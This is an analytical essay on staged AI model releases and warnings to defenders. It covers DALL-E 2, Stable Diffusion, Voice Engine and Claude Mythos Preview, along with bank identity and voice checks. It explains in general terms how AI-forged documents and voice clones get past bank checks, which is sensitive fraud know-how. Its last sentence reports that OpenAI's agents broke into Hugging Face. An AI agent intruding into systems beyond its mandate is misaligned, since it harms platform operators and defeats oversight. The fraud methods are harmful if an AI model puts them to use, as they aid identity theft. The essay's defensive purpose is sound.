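OpenAI was cautious again when it released DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, in April 2022. It had invited 23 outside researchers to look for problems, and one of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first. About 400 people had access in the early weeks, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). In May OpenAI began adding up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it opened a much larger trial. It ended the waiting list on September 28, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported.

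The company used these months to improve its filters. By July, when OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* announced the trial, the service rejected both uploaded pictures with realistic faces and requests for likenesses of public figures.

The London startup Stability AI staged the release of a similar model, Stable Diffusion, over a much shorter period. It offered the model to about 1,000 researchers on August 10 and to everyone on August 22, according to the AI news site ActuIA. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) explained that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (ETCentric, 2022) noted that the model also lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures.

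Even the short staged release did not go to plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's weights, the file of parameters needed to run it, leaked 12 days after a hosted version became available. A thousand researchers had copies of the file, and any of them could have leaked it.

OpenAI's caution with DALL-E 2 gained a little over four months at most. The model had been in preview for that long when Stable Diffusion became public, and people still on OpenAI's waiting list over the next five weeks could use Stable Diffusion instead. If OpenAI had opened its filtered service to everybody in April, a fraudster who wanted an unfiltered model would still have had to wait until August. The caution delayed that person only if OpenAI would otherwise have published DALL-E 2's weights, which it has never done.

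The preview may even have shortened the time before such models were widely available. OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document for DALL-E 2 that showing what the technology could do might lead others to invest in it. Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were eager to release the model because they saw others catching up. A private warning to defenders would have been less likely to encourage such investment than a public gallery of impressive pictures.

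How people used the time before full release matters as much as how long it lasted. During the GPT-2 delay, outside groups studied misuse and detection, and their results applied to other developers' models too. Most of the safety work that OpenAI described during the DALL-E 2 preview went into its own service, whose filters don't protect against models that lack them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that a developer cannot favor testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Such a board could also reserve places for defenders, whom a developer may overlook when it is seeking artists and researchers.

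### The photographed passport

The developer of an image model might overlook some defenders, such as firms that check identities remotely. Many banks let customers open an account without visiting a branch. The applicant photographs a passport or driving license and takes a selfie or a short video. Software, sometimes with a human reviewer, checks whether the document looks genuine and whether the two faces match.

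Checking identity from photographs works as long as few people can produce a convincing picture of a document that does not exist, or of a face that is not theirs. A border officer can tilt a passport to see the hologram and feel the paper, but a photograph does not capture most such features.

The image models of 2022 were poorly suited to forging documents because they garbled text. By 2025, widely available models could produce legible text and change one part of a photograph without changing the rest. A forger can use these capabilities to put a new name or face in a photo of a real license.

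On November 13, 2024, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic but fake media made with AI (FinCEN, 2024). Banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, particularly ones involving forged identity documents, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024), fraudsters were using AI to get past identity checks cheaply so they could open accounts and move money through them.

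The alert gave banks a list of warning signs. RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024) repeats some that are unrelated to the picture, such as a high volume of rejected payments, or dealings with gambling sites and digital asset exchanges. Five years earlier, Solaiman and colleagues had similarly concluded about text that as fakes improve, their content reveals less and defenders have to look at the behavior around them. But a bank can observe suspicious account behavior only after the account is open, so these signs limit the loss without keeping the forger out.

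FinCEN also asked banks to put a set phrase in their reports so that it could find related cases. Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024) notes that New York's financial regulator had recently issued its own guidance on AI-related fraud. FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), a notice about investment scams, still referred banks to the 2024 alert.

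No reliable public figure seems to exist for how often banks' identity checks accept forgeries made with the image models of 2025 and 2026. Reports to FinCEN can't provide one because banks don't report forgeries they fail to notice.

An invented example shows how accurate a check would need to be. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 1,000 are forged, and its software correctly classifies 95% of the forged applications and 95% of the genuine ones. It catches 950 forgeries and misses 50, but it also flags 4,950 honest customers, so more than four in five of its alarms are false. At 99.9% accuracy, it misses one forgery and flags 99 honest customers. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that a practical detector for synthetic text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, when the best methods reached the low to mid 90s.

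### Whether image developers warned the banks

No known public record shows an image developer warning banks or identity-checking firms before a release. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) describes the first users of DALL-E 2 as artists, researchers and trusted users. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a first stage for researchers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers a later model, lists safeguards that include refusals by ChatGPT and software that screens users' requests. Such measures reduce misuse of the developer's own product but give a bank no information about its identity checks. A developer may have briefed some firms privately, which would not appear in release notes.

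The official warning therefore originated with banks that were already being attacked. They reported the fraud to FinCEN, which warned the other banks. Its alert came almost 27 months after the public release of Stable Diffusion and at least ten months after reports began to rise. Some of that delay is understandable, since the models of August 2022 could not yet forge a document well and a warning then would have been a forecast. A developer testing a newer model could have based a warning on evidence by asking the model for a driving license and looking at the result.

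The developer could also have delivered such a warning fairly easily through the specialist firms that sell identity checks to banks. Before releasing the model, it could have sent those firms a set of forged documents to test their software on, much as OpenAI published GPT-2's output before the full model. Firms whose software failed could then have started asking for evidence that a picture cannot supply, such as the signed data on a passport's chip, which many phones can read.

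## Voice cloning and bank voice checks

OpenAI warned banks about voice cloning on March 29, 2024, in its post about Voice Engine, a model that could clone a person's voice from only 15 seconds of speech. The first of the post's four recommendations for society was to phase out voice checks for access to bank accounts and other sensitive information. OpenAI showed the model to a small group of testers and chose not to release it widely "at this time". No image developer is known to have warned banks before a release.

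### A public warning without a date

OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022. By the time of the post, many people had already heard it in ChatGPT's preset voices and in OpenAI's text-to-speech service for developers. The company was holding back only the option to supply a new voice to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), a June follow-up, explains that the company had been showing the technology to senior policymakers around the world since summer 2023. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI scaled back its plans after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and others.

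Governments therefore had private notice more than six months before the public did. Banks apparently learned from the public post. The testers OpenAI named included an education company, a maker of video avatars and a hospital group helping patients who had lost their speech, but no bank or company that sells voice checks.

OpenAI's warning named the defense at risk, so any bank that used voice checks could tell that it applied. But OpenAI published no test of Voice Engine against a working voice check, so banks did not know how often clones would pass. It also gave no date by which banks should stop using voice checks and no release date for the model. By comparison, a software vendor that receives a report from Google's Project Zero knows that it has 90 days to fix the flaw.

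OpenAI's warning came before its own release, but after other companies' tools could already fool a bank's voice check. In February 2023 the Vice reporter Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using a voice clone from a free ElevenLabs service, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. ABA Banking Journal (2024), the American Bankers Association's magazine, wrote in February 2024 that voice had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics. On the day of OpenAI's post, Fortune (2024) noted that several startups already sold voice cloning, some of it to the public.

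So withholding Voice Engine gave banks little extra time, since a fraudster could use another voice-cloning tool. OpenAI's post mainly added a prominent developer's account of its own product, and some readers discounted even that. Biometric Update remarked that OpenAI "has rung this particular bell before", since it had described other unreleased tools as too powerful.

### How a voice check works, and why a clone passes it

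Biometric Update reports that Lloyds customers enroll by saying "my voice is my password", and that the software measures over 100 characteristics, including accent, speed of speech and the shape of the vocal cords. On later calls, comparing the caller's voice with the enrolled one produces a score rather than a yes or no, according to *What is Voice ID?*, a help page from the Irish bank AIB.

Many systems store each voice as a long list of numbers, which works like an arrow pointing in some direction. If *v* is the customer's voiceprint and *x* is the caller's sample, the software computes

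*s* = (*x* · *v*) / (|*x*| |*v*|)

This score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the voices have little in common. The bank accepts the caller if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. A customer with a cold or a bad line scores lower than usual, so the bank has to set *t* low enough to accept such customers but high enough to keep strangers out.

For biometric checks in general, NIST requires that no more than one impostor in 10,000 match. That figure assumes the impostor speaks normally and doesn't try to sound like the customer, so it measures how often two people happen to sound alike. A cloning model reproduces the same characteristics that the check measures, and *s* does not depend on whether a person or a computer made the sound. Once clones score in the same range as real customers, raising *t* rejects real customers along with the clones.

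Forensic examiners run into the same problem when a court asks whose voice is on a recording. They report a likelihood ratio:

*LR* = *P*(evidence | same speaker) / *P*(evidence | different speakers)

In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) had a practicing Czech examiner analyze genuine and cloned recordings of four public figures with the examiner's usual tools. The genuine recordings had likelihood ratios from 3.1 to 388, where a ratio above 1 favors the same speaker. Full clones from a 2022 open-source tool all had ratios below 1, and the examiner flagged every one as possibly synthetic. Full clones from ElevenLabs' 2024 service had ratios of 32.7, 14.9, 4.6 and 0.002. The examiner did not flag the first two, despite knowing that some recordings in the study were fake.

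In a separate listening test, one examiner recognized every genuine Czech sentence but failed to identify 12 of the 16 sentences from full ElevenLabs clones as fake. Another identified all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones fake. The study is too small to show how often clones fool examiners, but it shows that an expert with time and equipment can mistake a clone for the real speaker. A bank's software has only a short phone call to analyze.

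### How often clones get through

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, built a voice check from a standard research model and set its threshold to admit one stranger in 10,000. They tested it on voice clones of Mandarin speakers made with three freely available tools. The check accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on the tool. Clones from the most successful tool had an average similarity score of 0.68, while two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

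A clone was thus thousands of times more likely to pass the check than a stranger speaking normally. These figures are not a real bank's failure rate, because the check was a research model, although the paper's abstract refers to "commercial" systems. Each clone also used 20 minutes of the person's speech, far more than Voice Engine needed.

The evidence on checks that banks actually use is less detailed. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites independent security audits in which synthetic speech from easily available tools got past banks' working systems. These audits and Cox's experiment show that clones can beat real bank checks, but no bank seems to publish how often this happens.

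### What other companies released

OpenAI never released Voice Engine widely. More than a year after the announcement, BGR observed that the company had neither added voice cloning to ChatGPT nor sold it separately. OpenAI later offered a similar service, Custom Voices, to selected businesses. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access" to the service, but still only for eligible customers. According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers must go through the sales team, and the person whose voice is used must record a consent statement. OpenAI does not state in the guide whether the service uses Voice Engine or a successor.

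The guide also requires the voice in the consent recording to match the voice in the sample. OpenAI therefore relies on a voice comparison, the kind of check it told banks to stop using. A clone made with another company's tool could in principle defeat it.

Competitors have been less restrictive, so OpenAI's caution limited only its own product, as with DALL-E 2. xAI lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, and those in every US state except Illinois can make 30 voices for free, according to its guide *Custom Voices* (last updated October 2026). Open-weight cloning models are available to anyone. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including Qwen3-TTS from the Chinese company Alibaba. Listeners heard a real recording and a clone of the same sentence and had to pick the real one. They picked the Qwen3-TTS clone in 27% or 36%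 of rounds, depending on how the model received the voice. If the imitation were perfect, they would pick the clone 50% of the time.

### Altman's speech and the banks' reply

Sam Altman repeated the warning on July 22, 2025, almost 16 months after the post, this time directly to hundreds of regulators and bank executives at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, reports that he called it "crazy" for banks to authorize large transfers by voiceprint, because AI had "fully defeated" that check. He expected a fraud crisis "very, very soon" and convincing fake video calls after that.

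"Fully defeated" overstates the measured results, but perhaps not by much in practice. If a clone passes 43% of the time and a bank allows three attempts, at least one will succeed about four times in five, assuming the attempts are independent.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, hosted the discussion. Fortune's *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025) quotes her response to Altman's call for new ways to verify people: "That might be something we can think about partnering on." She offered to cooperate but did not attach a rule or deadline.

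Bankers responded the following week in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, said the industry had "known for a long time that voice ID is spoofable". Adam Gill of Stearns Bank wanted to keep biometrics but combine them with other checks. In a survey of 125 banking and payments executives that spring, a third had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for attacks, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey covered all kinds of deepfakes, so it does not show how many changed their voice checks.

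No bank appears to have announced that it was dropping voice checks because of OpenAI's warnings. Several kept them or adopted them for the first time:

- Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024 that it would introduce voice biometrics for phone customers, according to Biometric Update. That was weeks after OpenAI's post.
- AIB's undated help page describes Voice ID as something the bank is "phasing in".
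- Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts chose a system in 2025 that lets members reach their accounts "with just their voice", as Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* put it.
- Halifax, part of Lloyds Banking Group, can verify callers by voice, according to an undated decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service.
- First direct, another British bank, still had a web page on Voice ID that the ombudsman Webb linked to in a decision from around the start of 2026.

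The list is probably skewed, because banks advertise new security features but may drop old ones quietly. Still, *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, March 2026) described voice authentication as widely deployed in finance and public services. *Scam of the day* (Scamicide, February 2026) criticized banks that used it for still telling customers it was safe.

Banks had reasons to keep voice checks. HSBC (2020) credited its VoiceID with stopping £208 million of attempted fraud between January and mid-October 2020. This is the bank's own figure, from before good clones were easy to get, but voice checks still stop fraudsters who don't use a clone. Dropping the checks also has a drawback. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* points out that banks usually fall back on PINs, security questions or a conversation with staff, and voice checks were supposed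 to remove the weaknesses of those methods. OpenAI's post did not suggest a replacement.

Some companies that supply call centers stopped offering voice authentication, while others kept selling it. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026 as the end of support. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives the same end date. Cloning may not have been the reason. Amazon recommended that customers move to Pindrop, which also sells voice authentication, and the fraud consultant Simon Marchand told Biometric Update that Amazon had lacked expertise and invested too little.

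Microsoft, long a major investor in OpenAI, added voice checks instead, more than two years after OpenAI's advice. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice dated August 12, told customers they could authenticate callers by voice starting September 15. The product can also send one-time passwords and ask security questions, but these checks are optional.

### Whether layered checks still work

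Companies that sell voice authentication quickly rejected the advice. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (2024) appeared within two weeks and called the idea of retreating from voice checks "misguided and incorrect". In a later post, ValidSoft argued that voice biometrics work if the system also detects deepfakes. ValidSoft and Pindrop both have an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion, but their point is reasonable. A voiceprint check tests whose voice it is, a clone detector tests whether a human is speaking, and a one-time code tests whether the caller has the customer's phone. A fraudster might pass one of these checks and fail another.

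How much a detector adds depends on whether it recognizes clones from tools it wasn't trained on. Baroudi and colleagues tested a freely available detector on clones made with Qwen3-TTS. The detector had been trained on data from 2019. In seven of eight tests, it flagged the clones no more often than real recordings. In the worst test, it flagged 1% of the clones and 17% of the real recordings. The same detector caught 86% to 91% of clones made with an older tool, XTTS-v2. A paid service that its vendor updates regularly may well do better.

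Hong and colleagues trained a more modern detector. Its error rate, measured at the setting where it misses clones as often as it rejects real speech, was 0.83% on clones from the three tools used in its training and 24.84% on clones from eight unfamiliar systems. Bank of Ireland receives more than 11,000 calls a day. If a bank with that many calls screened them all with a detector that had the higher error rate, it would wrongly challenge about 2,700 genuine callers a day and still miss a quarter of the clones.

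Some of these problems can be fixed. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) argues that detectors for telephone banking should be trained on cloned voices sent through real phone calls. Biometric Update reports that software from another vendor, Veridas, passed an independent test that required it to block every fake. But passing shows only that the software blocked the attacks in the test, and new cloning models keep appearing. A developer could help by sending detection companies samples of a new model's cloned speech before releasing it, just as an image developer could send forged documents to identity-checking firms.

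A second factor is more dependable, though it raises doubts about how much the voice check adds. Suppose a clone passes the voice check half the time and a fraudster can get around a one-time code once in 100 attempts. If the two are independent, the fraudster succeeds once in 200 attempts. The code alone would stop 99 of every 100 attempts, and the voice check halves the number that still get through.

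The voice check and the one-time password may not be independent, however. Mitchell (2024), in *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication*, describes research by Pindrop in which fraudsters used synthetic voices to change customers' email and home addresses, which could let them receive the customers' one-time passwords. Fooling the weaker check could then be enough to pass both. Layering works only if a voice alone cannot change the contact details that the other checks use.

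Altman and the vendors disagree less on this point than they seem to. At the Fed, he criticized banks that let a voiceprint authorize a large transfer, and few people in the industry defend relying on voice alone for this. OpenAI's original advice was broader. It covered voice authentication for bank accounts generally, with no exception for banks that combine it with other checks.

### Who could have set a deadline

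One authority, NIST, did prohibit voice checks in July 2025, the same month as Altman's speech. Its new rules, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), allow some biometrics alongside a physical device but state that comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". The rules cover people logging in to government systems, so private banks don't have to follow them.

Each bank still decides for itself whether to replace its voice checks. In the Halifax case, the ombudsman wrote that how the bank sets up its security is "primarily a matter for its commercial judgment". Commercial considerations don't favor acting early, because a bank pays for a replacement and annoys its customers as soon as it switches, while its losses to voice clones are uncertain and may never become public. Operators ignored many emails about security flaws even when a fix was available, and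 OpenAI's request was harder to act on, because it meant giving up a convenient product that still appeared to work.

Call-center suppliers come closest to the position browser makers held with SHA-1. When Amazon closed Voice ID, every business that used it had a year to find an alternative, whatever it thought about the risk. Amazon could have used that year to move customers away from voice checks altogether, but it sent them to another seller.

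OpenAI had no such power over banks, but it could have made it harder for them to delay acting on its warning. It could have published how often Voice Engine passed a typical voice check, or announced the date of a wider release months ahead. When it widened access to Custom Voices in December 2025, its announcement to developers did not repeat the advice to banks.

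## Claude Mythos Preview: who was told, and in what order

OpenAI warned banks about Voice Engine but gave them no way to test their voice checks against it. Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws. The company let about 50 organizations use the model to search for flaws before access went on general sale. Other defenders had to rely on what Anthropic, their governments and the press told them.

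### Six weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic suspected during training that the model would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card, a document describing its abilities and risks, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version for signs that it might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. This was Anthropic's first such review. Internal use began on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement.

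Nicholas Carlini, who tests whether Anthropic's models could help hackers, was an early user. According to a Bloomberg account excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, Carlini stepped away from a wedding in Bali to try the model and found the results staggering.

Carlini and colleagues soon learned little from their usual tests, because the model solved most of them. They then asked it to find unknown flaws in real software, because it could not have memorized them. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides a 27-year-old bug. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask for a working exploit in the evening and have one by morning.

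The engineers' experience mattered most to people outside the software industry. Anthropic reported individual flaws privately to the maintainers. But if untrained people can produce exploits overnight, there are many more potential attackers, and every organization with a network has a reason to know about it.

Anthropic decided to release the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Its system card says that the company's safety policy did not require this limit. Anthropic was therefore free to choose whom to tell first and how long to wait.

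### Officials and partners before the launch

US officials heard about the model before the public did. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions "ongoing discussions" with them about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials and important companies before the launch, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration. Some government organizations, which Anthropic did not name, also tested the model.

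No public account seems to give the date of the first briefing, so it is unclear whether officials or partner companies were told first. By April 7 many partners had been using the model for "several weeks", so they probably started in March. Some of the world's largest software companies therefore got the model within about a month of Anthropic's own staff.

### Who was on the list

Anthropic announced the partnership, Project Glasswing, on April 7 and named twelve launch partners, counting itself. Seven of the other eleven were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco. The remaining four were two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software; and one bank, JPMorganChase. All twelve are American. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organizations that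 build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

Most of the named partners make products that other organizations depend on. Choosing them is close to Manion's advice to start at the top of the supply chain. It protects a small bank that installs the partners' updates, even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. It does less for software the bank wrote itself or for old systems that no vendor maintains.

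Anthropic also promised the project's partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software. Open-source maintainers could apply for access to the model. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body, similar to the clearinghouse proposed in 2024, might eventually take over this kind of work.

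The restrictions failed at least once. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks after the announcement that a handful of users in a private online chat had gained access to the model on the day it was announced. Partners used the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud provider, so Anthropic could still cut off anyone it caught. Stability AI could not do this after the Stable Diffusion file leaked.

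### The meeting at the Treasury

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks on the day of the launch. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later and reported that they had called it at short notice while many of the executives were already in Washington. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not.

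Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Regulators classed all the invited banks as important to the stability of the whole financial system. Anthropic was fighting the administration in court at the time because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about danger to the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

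The chief of the only bank known to have the model missed the meeting. The other banks got their official warning on the day of the public announcement, so they had little or no lead over anyone who read the news, unless Anthropic's earlier industry briefings had included them. They still had a head start over attackers, because the model was not on general sale.

It is less clear what the banks could do with the warning. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser flaw that could let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank, but only browser makers could fix it. A bank could prepare to install many more patches than usual and check that it could do so quickly. The meeting probably helped most by bringing this work to the attention of chief executives, who control budgets and can overrule managers reluctant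 to interrupt a service to patch it.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic attributed the limited release to its own test results and announced no such condition. Both accounts could be true, but a bank that believed Hassett would have expected the government to decide when the delay ended, while one that read Anthropic's announcement would have expected the company to wait for better safeguards.

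### What foreign authorities heard

No foreign central bank is publicly known to have been briefed before the launch. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on April 10, three days after the launch. The Bank of England was also planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives, according to a press report Bloomberg cited that day. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in mid-April that Anthropic had perhaps managed to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

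British banks received the warning before they had access to the model. The Paypers reported that Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and Northern Europe had promised in a television interview to extend access to UK financial institutions. At the end of May, Bailey said that UK banks had still not worked out access. He argued that a purely national approach could not work because banks in different countries are so heavily interconnected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Mythos Preview in April, so it must have had access by then.

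Even within the US, some official warnings took weeks. California's state cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC) issued its bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on April 28, three weeks after the launch. The bulletin gave the wrong launch date, which suggests that the center was working from public reports and had no direct contact with the company.

### Defenders outside the program

Smaller banks noticed that they had been left out. In a speech on May 1, the Fed's Michelle Bowman said that "banks of all sizes have expressed concern about access to the Mythos model". She called discussions like the April 7 meeting extremely beneficial, and said regulators would keep telling the institutions they supervise about such risks.

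| Group | First known notice | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Before April 7 | Some government testers had it before launch |
| Launch partners and over 40 others | By April 7, many in March | Many from March |
| Largest US banks | April 7 meeting, if not earlier | Only JPMorganChase named |
| Major Canadian banks | News of the launch, then April 10 meeting | None reported in April |
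| UK banks | News of the launch | Still unresolved at the end of May |
| About 150 organizations added in June | News of the launch, if not earlier | After June 2, subject to security checks |
| Smaller US banks | News of the launch | None reported |
| Independent security researchers | News of the launch | No general route at launch |

Leaving out independent researchers was a particular drawback because they find and report many of the flaws that vendors fix, and they have no stake in a vendor's reputation. In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic opened a larger verification program through which qualifying security professionals could apply for access to its later models at three levels.

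Anthropic had a good reason to keep the first group small. The model could write working attacks, and each new user increased the risk that it would be leaked or stolen. The reported breach on the first day showed that this was a practical concern. But a warning doesn't carry the same risk as the model. Anthropic could have briefed smaller banks through their trade associations in March without giving them access, though nothing in the public record shows that it did.

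### The June expansion and general release

On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included power, water, health care, communications and hardware companies, which the first group had largely lacked. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

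Anthropic chose organizations whose software would do the most damage if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A community bank or a rural hospital could not qualify on those grounds, but its suppliers might. Broadridge, which provides technology to much of the financial industry, joined in June.

Even after the expansion, the program had about 200 members. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the program reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

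Time was also running short, because Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. But on May 28 it had already announced plans to offer "Mythos-class" models to customers in the coming weeks.

Anthropic released the next model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and the more restricted Claude Fable 5, according to its system card (Anthropic, 2026). Customers already had access to both by June 12, when a US order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch them off. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

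The organizations added on June 2 had at most ten days before ordinary customers got Fable 5, a model of the same class, and they had to pass Anthropic's security checks before they could start. Some of the original partners had had about three months. The newcomers' position was better than these dates suggest, because restrictions on Fable 5 kept paying customers from getting the same help with hacking. For everyone outside the program, the May 28 announcement gave about two weeks' notice of a wider release, far less than the 90 days a vendor usually gets to fix a single flaw.

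### A senator's questions for the Treasury

The day after the expansion, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Bessent about the security of the financial sector. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published the letter, which only Warren signed. She was the committee's senior Democrat, so the letter came from the opposition.

Warren complained that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and had asked Anthropic for access to the model, while continuing to loosen bank supervision. In the letter, she also objected to cuts in the number of bank examiners and to the loss of almost a third of the staff of CISA, the US agency that helps companies and public bodies with cybersecurity. CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tells the banks what it finds. A small bank that cannot use Mythos may depend on such services.

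Warren's most specific objection was to a proposed rule that would let bank examiners act against a cybersecurity weakness only if it was "likely" to cause the bank material financial harm. Possible or plausible harm would not be enough. Warren argued that this standard is hard to meet when someone has discovered a flaw but nobody has yet exploited it.

The objection applies to advance notice in general. A developer's warning is most useful before the first attack, which is also when an examiner has the least evidence that an attack is likely. Under a strict reading of the proposed rule, a bank could hear on April 7 that attackers would soon be far more capable, do nothing, and face no action until the danger was easier to prove. The banking agencies acknowledged in the proposal that cybersecurity deficiencies could count as unsafe practice, so how much the rule would limit examiners depends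 on how they read "likely".

In the letter, Warren asked Bessent eight questions, including what the Treasury had done to protect financial institutions against attacks on previously unknown flaws. She requested answers by June 16, but a senator in the minority cannot usually force a department to reply.

### Two appeals to everyone

On June 22, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They warned that AI models would transform both attack and defense, and that the timeline was "not years, it is months". They wanted business leaders to make resilience a priority, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*.

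Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* (2026) described the three-page statement as light on details, and most of its practical advice was familiar. The agencies urged organizations to patch quickly, keep systems offline unless they need to be online, and use AI to find weaknesses sooner. They also warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers was shrinking, and organizations that patch slowly depend on that delay.

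A second appeal came from industry on August 27. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other organizations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that begins with a warning of "a limited window". Visa and Mastercard also signed (The Irish Times, 2026).

The letter asks every organization to treat cyber defense with the urgency of a major incident, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and find another way to protect any system it cannot patch without interrupting an essential service. It asks security companies to offer hands-on help to operators of critical infrastructure. It asks governments to pay for defense where essential services lack staff or money, and to widen access to AI tools. It asks AI companies to provide model access, training and "significant funding", especially for defenders with few resources.

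| | Glasswing launch, April 7 | Five Eyes statement, June 22 | Open letter, August 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | About 50 chosen organizations | Business leaders | All organizations, plus governments and AI companies |
| Weaknesses | Specific flaws, reported privately to maintainers | Slow patching, needless exposure to the internet | Unpatched software, weak authentication, excessive permissions, old systems |
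| Timing | Public report within 90 days | "Months" | "In the coming months" |
| Money | $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | None reported | Calls for funding without giving a sum |

The open letter came closer than the Five Eyes statement to naming obsolete defenses, but its terms were broad. A bank could reasonably interpret "weak authentication" as either including or excluding its voice check. OpenAI's 2024 post had named voice checks directly, but even that had little visible effect on banks.

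The signatories also made no measurable promises. OpenAI and Anthropic called on AI companies to provide significant funding, but neither said how much it would give. Some other signatories sell security products and would gain from a surge in spending, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* connected the letter to recent breaches involving AI models, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

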